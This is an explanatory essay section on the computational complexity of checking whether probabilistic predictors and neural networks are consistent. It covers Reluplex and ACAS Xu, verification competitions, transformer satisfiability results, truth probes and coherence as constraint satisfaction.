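*How to Verify Consistency of Probabilistic Claims* (2026) examines whether anyone can verify in polynomial time that a predictor's answers to many conditional questions are consistent, and relates this to safety arguments based on honesty. *On the Complexity of the Compatibility Problem for Succinctly Encoded Conditional Distributions* (Emerson, 2026), from the same month, shows how difficult the task can be when the predictor is a program that can answer exponentially many questions. The predictor gives the probability of *y* for each *x* and of *x* for each *y*, and the problem is to decide whether a single joint distribution agrees with both.

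For two yes-or-no questions, this is easy. Suppose a predictor gives these four probabilities:

| Question | Probability |
|---|---:|
| The train is late, if it rains | 0.6 |
| The train is late, if it is dry | 0.2 |
| It rained, if the train was late | 0.5 |
| It rained, if the train was on time | 0.2 |

According to the first two answers, rain multiplies the odds of a late train by (0.6/0.4) ÷ (0.2/0.8) = 6. According to the last two, a late train multiplies the odds of rain by (0.5/0.5) ÷ (0.2/0.8) = 4. These factors must be equal in any joint distribution, so the answers are incoherent. Changing the third answer to 0.6 would make both factors 6.

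If *x* and *y* can each take many values, the same test applies to every choice of two values for *x* and two for *y*. A program can run all these tests in polynomial time if it is given the probabilities in a table. But a neural network can calculate probabilities for inputs of *n* bits, which have 2ⁿ possible values, without storing a table. Emerson proves that when none of the probabilities is zero, deciding whether such a compact predictor is coherent is coNP-complete. One failed test is a short certificate that the predictor is incoherent, but there may be no short certificate that it passes every test. The reverse holds for a finite list of probabilities, where coherence has the short certificate.

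If probabilities can be zero, the problem is PSPACE-complete. Some contradictions then appear only when a chain of conditional probabilities returns to its starting point, and the chain can be exponentially long. Even when the answers are coherent, the joint distribution behind them may have no compact description.

Emerson concludes that designers have to trade off speed, flexibility and coherence. They can use a restricted kind of model that calculates every probability from one joint distribution, or keep a fast and flexible model and expect it to be incoherent sometimes. LawZero's predictor would be a flexible model, which fits the admission that it will never be perfectly consistent.

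Random tests can still show how common the violations are. If an auditor picks 10,000 sets of four answers at random and finds no violation, the true rate is probably below 0.03%. But in Emerson's proof, the only violations may involve a single value of *x* out of 2ⁿ, which a random test would almost certainly miss. An auditor worried about a few dangerous questions would have to know which ones to ask.

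## Checking the network itself

A trained network is a file of numbers, and its owner can read all of them. An auditor could in principle analyse these numbers to establish something about every answer the network would give, without having to guess which questions are dangerous. But the numbers are not statements, so it is unclear what would count as a contradiction among them.

### From a table to a network

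The developers of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, have stored the same knowledge both in a lookup table and in neural networks. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes an early version whose table took up more than 2 gigabytes. The table scored five possible instructions, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict", for each combination of measurements like the distance and speed of another aircraft. An array of 45 small neural networks can replace the table and takes up less than 3 megabytes.

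An engineer can correct one entry in the table without affecting the others. In a network, the knowledge is spread over the weights, and each weight can affect the advice for many situations, so no single number holds a piece of advice. The network uses this knowledge only when an input requires it. The table has a fixed, finite list of entries, but the networks give advice for every measurement in between, including situations nobody has considered.

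A language model has the same features on a much larger scale. The hundred million statements in GPTKB are a record of a model's answers, not a list stored in the model. Some facts may be less spread out than others. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues changed the weights in one layer of a language model so that its output put the Eiffel Tower in Rome. But Roi Cohen and colleagues found in 2023 that edits like this often leave related answers unchanged, so correcting a fact can introduce a contradiction.

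### What would count as a contradiction?

One account of what a network believes is based only on its answers. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that believing something largely consists of being disposed to say and do certain things. In this sense, a network contradicts itself if it gives conflicting answers to some pair of inputs. The best argument for this account is that people act on the answers and can compare them without a theory of what happens inside the network.

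In 1982, David Lewis described a contradiction among his own beliefs. He had thought that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He used different beliefs on different occasions, so the conflict never showed.

On a second account, a contradiction is a conflict between internal representations. Jerry Fodor held that to believe something is to have a mental sentence with that meaning, stored in a way that guides reasoning and action. The best argument for this account is that answers and beliefs can differ. A model might answer that the Earth is flat when playing a fictional character and that it is round when a student asks. These answers conflict, but the model may represent only one of them as true.

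Others deny that a network contains definite beliefs to find. In 1990, William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon trained a small network to classify 16 sentences, such as "dogs have fur", as true or false. They trained another network on the same sentences plus one more. The weights of the two networks differed throughout, and no particular part of the second network stored the extra sentence. People ordinarily think of beliefs as separate items, each of which can cause an action on its own. Ramsey, Stich and Garon concluded that if human memory works like these networks, beliefs of that kind do not exist. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model does not have beliefs in the full sense, partly because it cannot check its words against the world and revise them.

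The experiment with 16 sentences shows that a network's weights need not divide neatly into beliefs. It leaves open whether beliefs correspond instead to patterns in the network's activity, as Andy Clark replied. But an aircraft that receives "strong left" and "strong right" in nearly the same situation is in danger whether or not its network believes anything. Checking the network's answers for conflicts is therefore useful whichever of the three accounts is right.

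### Turning clauses into network units

Checking a network's answers for every possible input can be as hard as checking a list of premises, because a network can encode such a list. The ACAS Xu networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total, *z*, if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*).

Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Katz and colleagues represent the clause (*u* ∨ *v* ∨ *w*) as

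*y* = 1 − ReLU(1 − (*u* + *v* + *w*))

If all three literals are false, the ReLU outputs 1, so *y* is 0. If at least one is true, the number going into the ReLU is zero or negative, so the ReLU outputs 0 and *y* is 1. The network calculates ¬*u* as 1 − *u*, and its last unit adds up the results for all the clauses. The clauses are consistent exactly when some input makes this total equal to the number of clauses.

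The host's premises about Ann, Ben and Cara make six clauses, so the network has three inputs and six ReLUs. The two seating plans with everyone at one table give a total of 3, and the other six plans give 5. No plan gives 6, because the premises contradict each other.

But a network's inputs need not be 0 or 1. If *a*, *b* and *c* are all 0.5, the literals in every clause add up to 1 and the total is 6, as if half of each guest sat at each table. To exclude such inputs, Katz and colleagues add two ReLUs for each input *x*, which calculate

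ReLU(ε − *x*) + ReLU(*x* − 1 + ε)

where ε is a small positive number. As printed, their proof requires this sum to be between 0 and ε, but that is true for every *x* from 0 to 1, including 0.5. Requiring the sum to equal ε would work, because only *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 achieve that. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange repaired flaws in the proof in 2021, and the theorem holds. It is NP-complete to decide whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies a given set of linear conditions on the input and output.

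An input that satisfies the conditions is a short proof that such an input exists, because anyone can run the network on it to check. If no input satisfies them, there may be no short proof of that. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that proving a bound on the output for all inputs is coNP-hard, even for a network with one hidden layer and a single output.

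### Two copies of one network

The claim that no two inputs get contradictory answers covers every pair of inputs. To check it, a verifier puts two copies of the network side by side, with the same weights but separate inputs, and searches for a pair of inputs that get contradictory answers.

This check can also be as hard as testing a list of premises for consistency. Suppose we add an input *s* to the host's network, and the network outputs ReLU(*s* + total − 6). If all inputs are 0 or 1, the output is 1 when *s* is 1 and all six clauses are true, and 0 otherwise. If *s* records a job applicant's sex, two applicants who differ only in *s* get different outputs exactly when the rest of their data satisfies all six clauses. No data can satisfy all six, so two such applicants always get the same output, but proving this amounts to proving that the host's premises are inconsistent.

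The verifier also needs an exact definition of which inputs should get the same answer. A rule that nearby inputs always get the same answer would be too strict. If the inputs vary continuously and the network gives more than one answer, there is a boundary somewhere, with inputs on either side of it that are as close together as you like. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, therefore apply the rule only where the network is confident:

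for all *x* and *x*′, if *x* and *x*′ are close and conf(*x*) > κ, then class(*x*) = class(*x*′)

Here class(*x*) is the network's answer, conf(*x*) is the probability it gives to that answer, and κ is a threshold. One pair of inputs is enough to show that the rule fails. The verifier can also repeat the check with different thresholds to find the lowest κ for which the rule holds. The same formula covers fairness if "close" means that two people differ in a sensitive attribute, such as sex, but are otherwise similar.

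For aircraft, "close" can mean a small difference in the measurements. A verifier for a language model would need a formula that determines when two questions mean the same thing or when two answers cannot both be true, and nobody has such a formula for ordinary language.

Two copies can also reveal only a conflict between two answers. Any two of Lewis's beliefs about Nassau Street can be true together, so detecting the conflict among them would take three copies. If a network affirmed each of the 55 premises about eleven guests and ten tables in answer to a separate question, detecting the conflict would take 55 copies.

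### What verifiers can handle

Katz and colleagues tested the ACAS Xu networks with a program called Reluplex, which works much like a clause-learning solver. Each ReLU is either active and passes its input on, or inactive and outputs 0. Once the state of every ReLU is known, only linear equations and inequalities remain, which a computer can solve efficiently. Each network has 300 ReLUs, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states. Reluplex guesses some states and calculates limits on the values of the other units. These limits often determine the other units' states. Guessing about 10% of the states was often enough to determine the rest.

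One property was that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 of the 45 networks in about 110 hours total and ran out of time on the other four. In another test, Reluplex took 11 hours to find a situation where a network's advice differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy.

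Comparing two copies of a network was harder, because it doubles the number of ReLUs and the inputs are not restricted to a small region. In 2017, Reluplex could do this only for small networks. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) reports that newer methods have made such checks feasible. It suggests that trained networks may use far fewer combinations of ReLU states than are possible.

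Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the networks that current verifiers compete on. These are some examples:

| Network | Parameters | What the verifier checks |
|---|---:|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Variants of a sentence get the same label |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice is correct throughout a range of situations |
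| SAT formulas written as ReLU networks | 100 to 35,000 | A test for bugs in the verifiers |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Tiny changes to an image do not change its label |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values do not change the label |

These are the sizes of the networks in the contest, and a verifier can still run out of time on them. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty. Each question about VGG-16 concerns small changes to a single image, and a claim about every pair of images would be far harder to prove.

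Verifying the sentence classifiers comes closest to checking whether a chatbot gives the same answer to different wordings of a question. One classifier detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the verifier checks the classifier on every list in a region that contains the known variants of a sentence. The proof covers the small classifier but not the language model that produces the numbers, and a new wording could fall outside the verified region.

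The 2026 contest introduced a format that can describe running the same network on several inputs, so researchers can state claims about pairs of inputs directly. For example, some networks in the contest estimate how many records a database search will find, and must give a larger output for a larger input. A two-person team built the runner-up, vibecheck, in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code.

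### Finding a contradiction and ruling one out

Trying different inputs can show that a network contradicts itself, since one conflicting pair is enough, but ruling out contradictions takes a proof that covers every input. ACAS's developers had tested an earlier system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that such testing cannot exclude errors in the situations between those tested.

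The contest's rules reflect this difference. If two verifiers disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply an input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input to check. One set of test networks, SoundnessBench, contains violations designed to be hard for standard search methods to find. A verifier that reports that no violation exists just because its search found none will give the wrong answer on these networks.

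Even a single input can be ambiguous if it lies very close to a boundary, because computers round numbers in different ways. Earlier contests allowed a small tolerance when they checked violations. According to Ladner and colleagues, this meant the judges could count both verifiers as correct when one proved a property and the other refuted it. Under the 2026 rules, the judges therefore penalise a verifier that claims a proof only if the violation is exact.

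### Transformers

Checking a transformer can be much harder than checking a ReLU network, because a transformer's input can vary in length. A single pass through a transformer can compute only fairly simple functions, but a verifier has to consider every possible input. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies this problem for encoders, which read a text and give one verdict without writing anything. The basic question is whether any input makes the encoder answer "yes". For example, an engineer can ask whether an encoder ever accepts a file with a missing value.

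| Assumptions | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Any input length, unlimited precision | Undecidable |
| Any input length, precision that grows with the logarithm of the length | Undecidable |
| At most *n* tokens, with *n* written as *n* strokes | NP-complete |
| At most *n* tokens, with *n* written in binary digits | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Any input length, fixed number of bits per value | Decidable but NEXPTIME-hard |

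The undecidability results require encoders that can calculate with token positions and attend only to the highest-scoring tokens. NEXPTIME is like NP, except that certificates can be exponentially long. The way *n* is written matters because about 20 binary digits are enough to set a limit of a million tokens, so an input can be exponentially longer than the description of the limit.

*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simpler transformer in which each attention step selects exactly one token. It proves that deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one input is EXPSPACE-complete, which places the problem among the hardest that a program can solve with exponential memory. Deciding whether two of these transformers accept the same inputs is equally hard. No polynomial-time method can solve either problem, whether or not P equals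 NP. The results also hold when the transformer stores its numbers with a fixed number of bits.

The proof uses transformers that can check very long counts. For example, a transformer can require its input to contain the numbers 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on up to 1111, separated by markers. At each marker, the transformer uses attention to find the previous marker and checks that the number has gone up by one. Bergsträßer and colleagues combine such counters to construct transformers whose size grows only polynomially with *n*, but whose shortest accepted input has at least 2 to the power of 2ⁿ symbols. An accepted input is then too long to write down, so it can't be used as a certificate.

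Real language models have a maximum input length, so nobody needs to consider inputs of that size. The maximum also makes the check decidable, since a program could try every input. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 2 × 10⁴² inputs of nine tokens, roughly ten times the number of lines Cherniak's ideal computer could check in the history of the universe. A better method would have to rule out many inputs at once, as Reluplex does.

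Bergsträßer and colleagues write that today's verifiers mostly cannot handle transformers, though they suggest that transformers unable to encode large counters may be easier to check. The vision transformers in the 2026 contest have only two or three layers and read images of a fixed size. Gemma 3 4B, a small language model by current standards, has about 50,000 times as many parameters as these vision transformers.

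### Looking for contradictions in the activity

Researchers often look for internal representations with probes, simple classifiers trained to predict something from a network's activity. *When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026), a preprint from August, used probes to study how Gemma 3 4B processes impossible statements. Its 85 statements came from 17 philosophical examples, each with four versions and a similar but coherent control. One example was a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle, and its control was a square inside a circle.

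The model had to label each statement coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. It chose the expected label for 47 of them. It called 58 statements paradoxical, including 8 of the 17 coherent controls.

The probe used the model's activity just before it answered to predict whether statements outside the probe's training data were coherent. Lee averaged the probe's accuracy on coherent and incoherent statements, so that guessing would score 0.5. The probe scored 0.50 at the model's input and 0.79 at its best layer, the 18th of 34. Classifiers that used only the length or wording of the statements scored at most 0.54. The model's own answers scored 0.67 when the three incoherent labels counted as one, so its activity contained information that its answers did not fully reflect.

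It is less clear what this information is. All the coherent statements were controls, so the probe may have learned to recognise some feature of the controls other than coherence. The experiment also did not test whether the model uses the information. Lee suggests testing this by changing the activity and seeing whether the answers change.

Earlier attempts to find a model's representation of truth had similar problems. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues searched for a pattern in a model's activity that assigns a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to 1. But Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that many patterns unrelated to truth also satisfy this condition. When they added one of two random words to each text, the method sometimes detected which word they had added instead of whether the statement was true. The same year, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann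 found that probes trained on ordinary statements often failed on negated ones. If a probe marks both a statement and its negation as true, the contradiction may be in the probe rather than the model.

Even a perfect probe for impossible statements would only detect incoherent statements in the prompt, not check the model's knowledge for consistency. Each of Lewis's three beliefs is coherent on its own, so someone would have to know which beliefs to combine and put all three in the same prompt. A perfect probe for truth would be more useful, because it could show which of many statements the model represents as true. Someone would still have to choose the statements and test the resulting list of premises with a solver.

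### Coherence as a compromise

The checks so far test whether there is any contradiction. *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (Thagard and Verbeurgt, 1997) instead describes a way to measure how well a set of beliefs fits together. The method divides the beliefs, called elements, into accepted and rejected ones. A positive constraint connects two elements that support each other, and is satisfied if both are accepted or both are rejected. A negative constraint connects two that conflict, and is satisfied if exactly one is accepted. Each constraint has a weight, and the most coherent division has the largest total weight of satisfied constraints.

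The dinner for three fits this definition if "accepted" means a seat at table 1, "rejected" means a seat at table 2, and every two guests have a negative constraint between them. No seating satisfies all three constraints, but putting Ann at table 1 and the others at table 2 satisfies two, which is the maximum.

As with weighted two-literal clauses, a program can quickly test whether all the constraints can be satisfied, but finding the best compromise when they can't is NP-hard. Thagard and Verbeurgt prove the hardness using MAX CUT, the problem of dividing the points of a graph into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. When all the constraints are negative and have equal weight, finding the most coherent division is the same problem as MAX CUT.

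They also describe a simple neural network that searches for a good division, with one unit for each element. Positive constraints become links through which two units raise each other's activity, and negative constraints become links through which they suppress each other. All the units start with the same low activity and update together until their values stop changing. The network then accepts the elements whose units have positive activity.

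This worked well in practice. Some networks modelled arguments from science and law with more than 150 propositions, and others had over 400 units and 10,000 links. All of them settled in fewer than 200 rounds of updates, and larger networks needed hardly more rounds than smaller ones. One network searched descriptions of 25 Shakespeare plays for the closest match to *West Side Story* and returned *Romeo and Juliet*.

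Thagard and Verbeurgt could not prove that such a network always finds the best division, or even that it always settles. They compared it with semidefinite programming, which guarantees at least 87.8% of the maximum weight. The two methods gave equivalent results in their tests, apart from how they handled ties. NP-hardness therefore did not prevent a simple network from finding good divisions on these problems.

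A coherent division can still be completely wrong. Swapping the accepted and rejected elements satisfies exactly the same constraints, so a set of beliefs and its opposite have the same total weight. Thagard's models of scientific reasoning avoid this by giving observations extra support. Van Rooij and Wright (2006), in *The Incoherence of Heuristically Explaining Coherence*, also object to the theory as an explanation of human reasoning. One difficulty is that if people use a shortcut that sometimes misses the most coherent division, the theory does not quite describe how they think.

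These results are hard to apply to a trained language model. In Thagard and Verbeurgt's networks, researchers chose the propositions, gave each one its own unit and specified the links. These networks are therefore closer to a list of premises than to knowledge spread over billions of weights. They also update the same units until the values settle, while a transformer produces each token with one pass through a fixed number of layers. A language model might still learn to find good compromises, but training on text by people who disagree can also reward it for giving different answers in different contexts. Even if its activity settled on a coherent set of beliefs for one prompt, the next prompt could produce a set that contradicts the first.
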